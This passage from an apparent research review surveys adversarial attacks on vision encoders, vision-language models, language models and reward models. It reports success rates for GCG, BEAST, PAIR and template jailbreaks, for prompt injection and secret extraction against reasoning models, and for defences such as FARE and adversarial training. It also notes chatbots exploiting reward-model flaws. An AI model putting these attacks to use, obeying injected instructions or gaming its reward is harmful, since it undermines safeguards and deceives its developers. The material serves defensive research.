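Some of the apparent robustness may also come from training on images similar to the test images. Extra training data helped most with the artistic pictures, and Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large datasets already contain similar ones. Training on many such pictures does not necessarily make a model harder to attack.

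The DINOv2 models are a better test of the effect of size because all four were trained on the same 142 million images. The larger ones did better, so size probably does help against these alterations.

### Average errors and worst-case errors

A model can have a lower average error rate and still be fooled just as often by a determined attacker. Suppose there are 1,000 possible alterations of a picture, of which 100 fool a small model and 10 fool a large one. A randomly chosen alteration fools the small model 10% of the time and the large one 1% of the time, but an attacker who searches through all 1,000 fools both every time.

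Zimmerli and colleagues measured something close to the random case, because they did not adjust the colours, masks or backgrounds to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. They acknowledge that gradient-based attacks might not follow the same trends. Even among their fixed alterations, the strongest circle mask made the CLIP model with an average attack success rate of 18.5% fail on 69.8% of pictures.

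Training on similarly altered pictures can also make up for a difference in model size. On one of the hardest polygon masks, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 26% of pictures from ten classes correctly, while a DINOv2 model with more than three times as many parameters reached 87%. Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 on a milder mask raised its accuracy to 87%. The gain extended to masks with new shapes but not new colours. People scored over 93%.

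### Gradient attacks on encoders of different sizes

An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other software can use for many tasks. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of DINOv2 encoder on a retrieval task, in which the system finds other pictures of the same building. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked three sizes of CLIP encoder on ImageNet classification, using the first two attacks in AutoAttack. The table shows retrieval scores out of 100 for DINOv2 and accuracy in percent for CLIP.

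| Encoder | ℓ∞ budget | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S, 21 million parameters | 3/255 | 84.5 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, 86 million | 3/255 | 88.2 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, 300 million | 3/255 | 88.9 | 0.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 2/255 | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-H (larger) | 2/255 | 77.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-g (largest) | 2/255 | 77.8 | 0.0 |

DINOv2 models did best in the tests with fixed alterations, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones, but all three sizes failed almost completely under a gradient attack. CLIP's failure is less surprising because its perceptual manifolds fill nearly the whole space of possible images.

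These results show that size alone does not make the encoders robust at these budgets. A larger encoder might still need a slightly larger perturbation or a longer search, but the results cannot show such a small benefit because every score is at or near the bottom of the scale. To find out, researchers would have to measure the smallest perturbation that succeeds at each size.

CLIP's text encoders give a more informative comparison, because the attack leaves some accuracy to measure. Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed a single character in each news article before CLIP classified it by topic. ViT-L kept 60% of its original accuracy, and the larger ViT-H and ViT-g each kept 53%. ViT-L comes from a different developer, so its training may explain the difference, but there is no sign that size helped.

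Vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model, may not become more robust with a larger language model either. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites PGD experiments from 2024 in which neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution improved robustness.

One-step attacks can overstate the robustness of large models too. Gupta and Passerone (2025) tested a ConvNeXt-L with 198 million parameters on ten ImageNet classes in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*. The model classified 89.4% of pictures correctly under a one-step attack but only 8.4% under PGD with the same budget. The low PGD accuracy is not surprising if pixel values run from 0 to 1, because the budget of 0.1 is then large, at about 26/255.

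Belousov and colleagues tested a defence that seems to work better on larger encoders. It reduces each colour channel to three levels by dithering, which spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. Under an attack designed to survive changes to the picture, the retrieval score rose with encoder size from 72.0 to 82.8 to 88.9, but the attacker did not know about the dithering. The researchers tested informed attacks only on the smallest encoder, and some of those attacks were clearly weak. One left an undefended model with 91.6% accuracy, whereas the original attack reduced it to 0.4%. The scores therefore don't show that large encoders with dithering can resist an attacker who adapts to it.

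### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder without changing its weights. Replacing it with a robust version could protect all of them, provided that the new encoder gives nearly the same embeddings for ordinary pictures. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, designed a method called FARE for this purpose. It minimises

L(x) = max over z within ε of x of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

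Here φ is the encoder in training, φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder, and z is an attacked version of image x. PGD searches for the z whose embedding is farthest from the original embedding of x, and training then updates φ to bring the two embeddings closer together. The method needs no labels or captions.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the angle between its embedding and the embeddings of texts such as "a photo of a cat". Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine of this angle changes by at most

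2 × ‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖ / ‖φ_orig(x)‖

For example, if fine-tuning moves an embedding by 5% of its length, no cosine changes by more than 0.1. Small movements therefore leave most classifications unchanged.

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP for two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. This took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. They then put the encoder into LLaVA, an open vision-language model, without retraining the language model. The captioning rows give CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The other rows give accuracy in percent.

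| Task | Encoder | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | Original | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Captions (COCO) | FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| Questions (VQAv2) | Original | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Questions (VQAv2) | FARE | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| Classification, 13 datasets | Original | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Classification, 13 datasets | FARE | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

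FARE adds robustness to an encoder that had almost none, but attacks still do a great deal of damage, and performance on unaltered images falls.

The defense looks more effective when the attacker wants a particular output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce exact sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 10,000 attack steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They succeeded on all 150 attempts with the original encoder and on none with FARE. This is compatible with the previous result because targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones.

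FARE also helped against jailbreaks, inputs that make a safety-trained model comply with requests it should refuse. With unaltered images, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. Attacks with an image budget of 16/255 raised these numbers to 24 and 15, so FARE removed most of their effect. At 64/255, the numbers rose to 36 and 23. The researchers warn that better jailbreak attacks might do more damage.

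Larger encoders gained little more from FARE than smaller ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy under attack at 2/255 and found 47.6% for ViT-L, 48.4% for ViT-H and 41.8% for ViT-g. They suggest that a smaller training batch may have lowered ViT-g's accuracy. Adversarially training the image encoder also gave no protection against the one-character text attack. ViT-L's accuracy under that attack was 44.5% with a robust image encoder and 63.2% after they adversarially trained the text encoder too.

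Newer fine-tuning methods produce somewhat more robust models. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that average accuracy across 15 datasets under AutoAttack was 2.7% for ordinary CLIP, 37.2% for FARE and 43.9% for its own best method.

### Adversarial training from the start

FARE has to keep its embeddings close to those of a non-robust encoder. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removed this constraint by training a CLIP model on adversarial images from the start, using web images from DataComp-1B. The model correctly classified 60.0% of ImageNet images under attacks of size 4/255, compared with 35.4% for FARE, and 74.8% of unaltered images, compared with 70.8%. The new encoder was also larger and used higher-resolution images, so adversarial training from the start may not account for the whole gain.

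When Wang and colleagues attacked a vision-language model built on this encoder, the perturbations sometimes formed written words. These resemble the recognisable features that appear in attacks on robust image classifiers.

### Adversarial training of multimodal language models

The most detailed comparison of these approaches is by Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They trained versions of LLaVA with different image encoders in two stages:

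1. Train a projection layer on pictures with captions, so that it converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use.
2. Train the projection layer and the language model together on questions and instructions about pictures.

For some versions, they also used adversarial training in the second stage, with three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. The image encoder's weights stayed fixed.

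The table shows average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets. The attack is a strong combination of methods with a budget of 8/255. The "web-scale" encoders come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* and were adversarially trained on captioned web images.

| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
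|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary CLIP, adversarial second stage | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| Web-scale ViT-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Web-scale ViT-L, adversarial second stage | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. Replacing FARE with the web-scale ViT-L, an encoder of the same size, raises scores under attack by 28.5 points on captioning and 11.7 on question answering, and also improves both scores on unaltered images. The adversarial second stage raises the scores under attack by another 1.9 points on captioning and 4.3 on question answering.

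Compared with ordinary CLIP, the most robust version loses 8.2 points on clean captions and 5.2 on clean questions. About half of each loss comes from the encoder and the rest from the adversarial second stage. The training has made the model much more robust but has not removed the weakness, since attacks at 8/255 still cut its caption score by more than half.

#### Why the encoder has to be robust first

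Adversarial training in the second stage worsened every clean score for ordinary CLIP and gave it no robustness. Wang and colleagues had also found that this kind of training ruined a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

A likely reason is that the language model receives only the encoder's output. If an attack can give a picture of a dog the same embedding as a picture of a cat, later layers cannot recover the difference. Training them to output "dog" anyway makes them rely less on the picture, which would explain the fall in clean performance.

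Updating the encoder during the second stage did not help, even when the encoder was already robust. In that case, updating it reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, probably because the short second stage damaged features that the encoder had learned from far more data.

#### Why robustness learned on images alone carried over poorly

The ViT-B encoder was adversarially trained to classify ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes. In LLaVA, it did worse than FARE both with and without an attack. It was especially bad at questions about text in pictures, answering 9.8% correctly without an attack, compared with 42.9% for ordinary CLIP. An ImageNet classifier can ignore the words on a sign if they don't help identify the class, but a language model may need them to answer a question.

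Malik and colleagues tested this explanation before training the full models. For each robust encoder, they trained a linear map from its embeddings to CLIP's, then used CLIP's text embeddings to classify attacked images from many datasets. Encoders adversarially trained on captioned web images did much better than those trained only on ImageNet.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of captions. The ViT-B is much smaller than the web-scale encoders and was trained on about a thousandth as many different pictures. Model size probably does not explain the whole difference, because a larger ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet also did poorly in the linear-map test. But none of the encoders was adversarially trained on a billion pictures without captions, so the amount of data could still explain much of the difference.

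Two versions of the web-scale ViT-H give a cleaner comparison. Both were adversarially trained on captioned web images, but one was then adversarially trained further as an ImageNet classifier. Using the encoder without this last step, LLaVA scored 44.2 on captioning under attack and correctly answered 42.3% of questions about text in unaltered images. Using the other encoder, it scored 32.9 and answered 21.0% correctly. Training to classify ImageNet seems to remove information that the language model needs, even from an encoder that is already large and robust.

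## Scaling experiments on language models

Making a language model larger protects it against some attacks on some tasks, but not reliably. Adversarial training has helped at every size tested, and larger models need fewer adversarial examples to benefit from it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, from models whose sizes differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

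### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of public text, so they differ mainly in size. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, but its developer has not released the training data, and its smallest model probably trained on more text than the others. The researchers replaced each model's output layer with a classifier, which left the Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

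Each Pythia classifier learned one of six tasks from 20,000 examples. The Qwen2.5 classifiers learned only the first four:

- Spam: decide whether an email is spam.
- IMDB: decide whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful: choose the more helpful of two chatbot conversations.
- Harmless: choose the less harmful of two chatbot conversations.
- PasswordMatch: decide whether two passwords are the same.
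- WordLength: decide which of two words is longer.

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests. Classification allows a fairer comparison across model sizes, because even the smallest Pythia model classifies 98% of unaltered emails correctly in the Spam task, while the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model refuses only 56% of harmful requests before any attack.

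Because text has no direct counterpart to a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the attacker may instead add a string of 10 or 25 tokens. The strength of the attack depends on how long the attacker searches for a good string. The added string should not change the right answer. PasswordMatch and WordLength guarantee this by design, and the researchers checked samples from the other tasks by hand.

The experiments used three automated attacks. The simplest tries random tokens until the attack succeeds. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, so it needs white-box access. BEAST builds an adversarial string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates, and needs only the model's outputs.

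Each attack builds a new string for each text. As with pictures, a universal string could do no better.

### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, larger Pythia models were much harder to attack. GCG succeeded on almost every review against the smallest model but on fewer than 20% against the largest. On Spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength.

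Qwen2.5 gave similarly mixed results, with larger models somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

Differences in ordinary accuracy may explain part of this pattern. On IMDB, accuracy on unaltered reviews rises from 86% for the smallest Pythia model to about 96% for the largest, so more reviews probably lie close to the small model's decision boundary. On Spam, the smallest and largest models are almost equally accurate, so there is less room for this kind of improvement.

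On StrongREJECT, larger models were consistently more robust. The researchers attribute this to the chat models' safety training, since larger models learn more from each adversarial example. This explanation is untested because they did not compare these models with versions that lacked the safety training.

### How attack success grows with computation

The attacker's side of the experiment gave much cleaner trends. Attack success rose smoothly with the computation spent on the search, and the researchers fitted it with a straight line:

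log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attack compute, and a and b are constants for a particular model and attack. Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of success by 10^a. If a = 1 and an attack succeeds 5% of the time (odds of 1 to 19), ten times the compute raises the odds to 10 to 19, or a success rate of about 34%.

Larger Pythia models needed more search steps for the same success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. Each step takes more compute on a larger model because the model itself takes more compute to run. To remove this effect, the researchers divided attack compute by pretraining compute. Larger models usually still required more compute to attack by this measure, but there were exceptions, such as on Spam, where extra compute helped BEAST more against larger models than against smaller ones.

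### Adversarial training

Each round of adversarial training had three steps:

1. Attack 200 training texts with the current model as the target, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and the unaltered training set, with at most 800 from the pool.
3. Train the model on these texts with their correct labels.

The attack grew from 8 to 64 GCG steps over the rounds, because the models soon learned to resist a search of fixed length.

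On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. The protection also held against attacks that used 128 search steps, twice the longest search used in training. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose accuracy.

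Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, and therefore with fewer examples, but they used more computation in total. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that started out more robust kept its lead but did not extend it.

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, the weaker attack. Training on random strings helped much less. It reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less.

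#### Moving the attack string

All the training attacks put their string at the end of the prompt, but a later test placed it 90% of the way through the text. On Spam, larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving.

The Pythia models were trained only on adversarial strings at the end of the prompt, and their robustness did not transfer to strings at the start at any model size. The researchers ran this test only once per model because it needed so much computation. Strings at the start are an unseen threat model for these models, even though a person would see little difference between the two positions.

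How well robustness carries over also depends on the task. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was robust to attacks at the 90% position on Spam but not on Harmless, a much harder task.

### Offence and defence

Howe and colleagues plotted the computation per text that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve.

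A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defence compute doubles the compute an attacker needs. All the measured slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defence compute would multiply the attacker's compute by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the attacker's. If both sides keep doubling their compute on a model of fixed size, attacks will succeed more often.

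The researchers nevertheless think that defenders could gain the advantage in the long run, because they can also switch to larger models. The curves for larger models lie closer to the region where attacking takes more computation than defending. If this trend continues, attacking a single text will eventually take more computation than the model's entire adversarial training.

This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters. The plot also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain and run the larger model, and the slopes are even less favourable to the defender when the attacker uses a new method or puts the string somewhere else. But a slope below 1 does not mean that attacking takes less compute overall, because the defender trains the model only once and this attacker has to repeat the attack for every text.

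### How defence compute grows with model size

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the public data from these experiments to measure how the resources needed for defence depend on model size. Canale preregistered the analysis, fixing the method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes. The analysis covers eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and its main task is Spam.

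For each model, Canale found the total defence compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% under 128 GCG steps. Attack success had to stay at or below 10% at the next test, and accuracy on unaltered emails had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. With N as the number of parameters, the fitted relationship is

defence compute ∝ N^0.60

The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. Pretraining compute for Pythia is proportional to N, because all the models were trained on the same amount of text. The table shows what the fit predicts for a model ten times as large.

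| Quantity | Exponent of N | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 1 | 10 |
| Defence compute | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| Defence compute as a share of pretraining | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Training examples for the defence | −0.42 | 0.38 |

Defending a model ten times larger takes about four times as much compute (95% interval 2.6 to 6), but defence compute as a share of pretraining compute falls to about 40% of its former level. Across the whole range of sizes, the share fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

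These results agree with those of Howe and colleagues, who counted total computation and so described larger models as less efficient. As models grow, the same defence takes less computation relative to the amount used to build the model.

The result also fits the offence–defence plot. The attacker in Canale's analysis always gets 128 search steps, which take ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large. The defender needs only four times as much compute to hold that attacker to 10% success. Moving to a larger model can therefore favour the defender, even though more adversarial training on the same model favours the attacker.

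#### A training recipe that changed with size

The exponent of 0.60 is probably too low. Howe and colleagues gave their smallest model 60 rounds of training and their largest only 5, so that each size used a similar amount of computation. The training attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over the course of each model's training, so small models trained against weak attacks for many rounds. This probably overstated the computation needed to defend small models and understated how fast it grows with model size.

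The four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, give an exponent of 0.25, but the 95% interval (−0.37 to 0.87) is too wide to confirm or rule out the bias. Weak evidence (p = 0.06) also suggests that the exponent rises with size, so the fit may underestimate the resources needed for models much larger than 2.6 billion parameters.

The exponents for the other tasks were 0.35 for IMDB, 0.40 for PasswordMatch and 0.49 for WordLength. None of the models trained on random strings instead of GCG reached the 10% target, so Canale could not estimate an exponent for them. The result is therefore specific to the training method as well as the kind of model.

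### The cost of a jailbreak

A larger model may take much more computation to attack with one method than with another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the computation needed to jailbreak chat models, using 200 kinds of harmful request and at most ten steps per attack. They compared GCG with two attacks that use ordinary language. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and JailBroken applies templates, such as one that asks the model to play a role.

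The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of FLOPs, at which half of the requests had succeeded, and the attack success rate after ten steps.

| Qwen2.5 chat model | GCG | PAIR | Templates | GCG success | PAIR success | Template success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
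| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. Templates still worked on 94% of requests against the largest model. An attacker who can choose the method will use one that needs little compute, so the increase for GCG offers little practical protection.

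Attacks on larger models take more compute partly because the models themselves take more compute to run. Each GCG step runs the target model on 128 candidate strings, so a step takes up to about 15 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence than the rise in compute that the larger model is harder to fool. The compute formulas also include a separate model that judges each answer. The judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the target's size, so the total rises more slowly for attacks that use little compute.

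Safety training can matter more than size, but it does not always help. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after successive stages of training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third.

The researchers also compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. This training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. They suggest that the safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which do not resemble the strings that GCG produces. As with image classifiers, a model that becomes more resistant to one kind of attack can become more vulnerable to another.

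### Reward models and other text scorers

Some language models score texts instead of writing them. Developers train chatbots using reward models, which score the chatbot's answers, and search engines use similar models to rank pages. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three strong reward models of different sizes, none of which is known to have had adversarial training.

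In three of the attacks, the attacker edits the worse of two answers until it outscores the better one. In the fourth, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the answer's score goes up. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Parameters | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
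| 1 billion | 86.0 | 86.3 | 95.0 | 0.46 |
| 3 billion | 57.3 | 68.3 | 89.7 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 84.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 2.01 |

The inserted sentence succeeded more than four times as often against the largest model as against the smallest, although it rarely worked on any of them. The middle model was the hardest to attack by editing. Size may not be the cause of either pattern, because the 8-billion-parameter model comes from a different Llama release than the other two. But the results show that a larger reward model is not necessarily more robust.

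Tamber and colleagues then trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward models against different attacks. Training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of those swaps from 95.3% to 68.3% but barely changed the rate for inserted sentences, which fell from 2.33% to 2.04%. Training on inserted sentences cut their success rate to 0.03%, but gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 92.0% of the time.

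Combining several kinds of adversarial training caused almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. With this training, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 64.7% of the time and inserted sentences 0.03% of the time, but natural-sounding swaps still succeeded 97% of the time.

Testing with a short attack search made adversarial training look much more effective than it was. Tamber and colleagues trained a model that retrieves documents to resist typos and word edits. With a short search, the attack succeeded 9% of the time against the trained model and 72% against the untrained one. With a longer and wider search, it succeeded 78% of the time against the trained model and nearly 100% against the untrained one. Training meant that the attack required a larger search, but it did not remove the weakness.

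More robust reward models can still be useful. A chatbot in training tends to exploit flaws in its reward model because doing so earns a higher score. When Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with the combined reward models, a judge model preferred these chatbots' answers slightly more often than those of chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model.

### More computation for each answer

Developers can also use more computation when a model answers. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, and more steps use more computation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and did not describe the attacks to the models.

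In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained instructions to output a particular word instead. In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

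In some cases, a little more reasoning made attacks more successful, perhaps because a model needs some computation to carry out the attacker's instructions. Further reasoning then made them less successful. Zaremba and colleagues also designed an attack to make the model reason less.

Longer reasoning helped much less when the rule was unclear. Reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule to an unfamiliar input, but it cannot fill gaps in the rule. The researchers tried to get advice on illicit acts, and even people often disagree about whether an answer to such a request breaks the rules. Attackers sometimes found a wording that the policy did not clearly forbid, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them.

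Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar results for open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, making a model answer when it reached the limit and prompting it to continue when it stopped early.

Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased its resistance to prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in a document) from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from the prompt from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused openly harmful requests.

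#### The RICH hypothesis

Longer reasoning has helped less against attacks on images. On a set of attacked photographs, it reduced the attack success rate against a version of o1 that accepts images only from 46% to 39%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which states that extra computation at answer time helps more when the model's training data better reflects the parts of the attacked input. Under this hypothesis, more reasoning helps little if an attack garbles the image so badly that the model cannot follow instructions about it.

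The researchers tested three vision-language models: LLaVA with its ordinary image encoder, LLaVA with the FARE encoder, and the model from *Double Visual Defense*, which had much more extensive adversarial training. A white-box attacker changed a picture to make the model misdescribe an object's shape, colour or texture. To increase the model's computation, they repeated a sentence in the prompt that contradicted the attacker's answer. The table shows the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded.

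| Model | ε = 16/255, no sentence | ε = 16/255, five repeats | ε = 64/255, no sentence | ε = 64/255, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| *Double Visual Defense* | over 100 | over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At the larger budget, the repeated sentence added about one step for ordinary LLaVA and 38 steps for the most robust model. FARE gained more at 16/255 than at 64/255, which the hypothesis predicts because the smaller changes are closer to those in FARE's training. However, repeating a sentence is a crude substitute for reasoning, and it gives the model part of the answer. Each average also comes from only 12 combinations of picture and question.

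A second experiment used actual reasoning on 200 photographs that other researchers had adversarially altered using a group of other models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unaltered, direct answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
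| *Double Visual Defense* | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

The two very large models lost much of their accuracy under attack, and reasoning recovered little of it. Their scores are not directly comparable with those of the smaller models, because the large models chose among 1,000 labels and the smaller ones among 30. Still, size clearly did not make up for the lack of adversarial training.

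This table supports RICH less strongly than it appears to. Under attack, reasoning added 6.5 points for ordinary LLaVA and 9.5 points for the FARE version, a small difference for a test of 200 pictures. The attack did not change the accuracy of the *Double Visual Defense* model's direct answers, so that model's 11-point gain is probably the ordinary benefit of reasoning about a picture.

McDonald and colleagues ran a more direct test on InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. They found that thousands of extra reasoning tokens gave a significant gain under attack only after they had made the model's image encoder more robust with the FARE method. Only the encoder's robustness changed in this comparison, so it is the best evidence that extra reasoning and a robust encoder work together.

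#### When attackers can read the reasoning

The benefits of longer reasoning also depend on keeping it hidden. Many companies show users only the final answer or a summary, but users of open models can see every step. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for unsafe content, models did worse on all three tests when they reasoned for longer. For R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000.

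A simple calculation explains why this can happen. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, given everything before it, then the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If the risk of a leak is a constant p = 0.0001 per token, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. The risk per token is not constant in real models, but extending a text can never reduce the number of leaks in it.

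The harm depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's final answer or actions, so a hidden instruction that appears in the reasoning may do no harm if the model then ignores it.

Hiding the reasoning does not remove the risk entirely. Wu and colleagues point out that many models can use tools while they are still reasoning, such as by sending a request to another program. A harmful action at that stage takes effect before the model gives its final answer. Attackers may also be able to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning.

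## Experiments on whether attacks transfer between models

An attack built on one model often works on another because both models have learned some of the same fragile patterns. Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack this way, but it can also make attacks built on that model more likely to work on others. Results for language models and vision-language models are less consistent, and none of the main experiments isolates the effect of the target model's size.

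### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, although they mean nothing to people. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f computes a number from a picture, with an average of 0 over all pictures. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

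E[ y × f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst allowed change:

E[ min over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. The many weak features in Tramèr and Boneh's example are non-robust because each one helps a little, but an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse them all.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that improves accuracy, robust or not. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that reverses those features in one will also work on the other.

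Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by training a network on pictures with wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on a set of pictures.
2. Choose a new class for each training picture, and change the picture slightly so that the network assigns it to that class. A dog still looks like a dog.
3. Label the changed picture with the new class.
4. Train another network from scratch on these pictures, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

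The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test pictures, in percent. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| New class fixed for each original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most striking because a network that relied on what people see would score close to zero. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", for example, such a network will call real dogs cats. The network in the experiment got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned also worked on real pictures.

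To connect this with transfer, the researchers trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Shared features would produce this pattern, though five architectures is a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that did not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify from them, so some adversarial examples have another cause.

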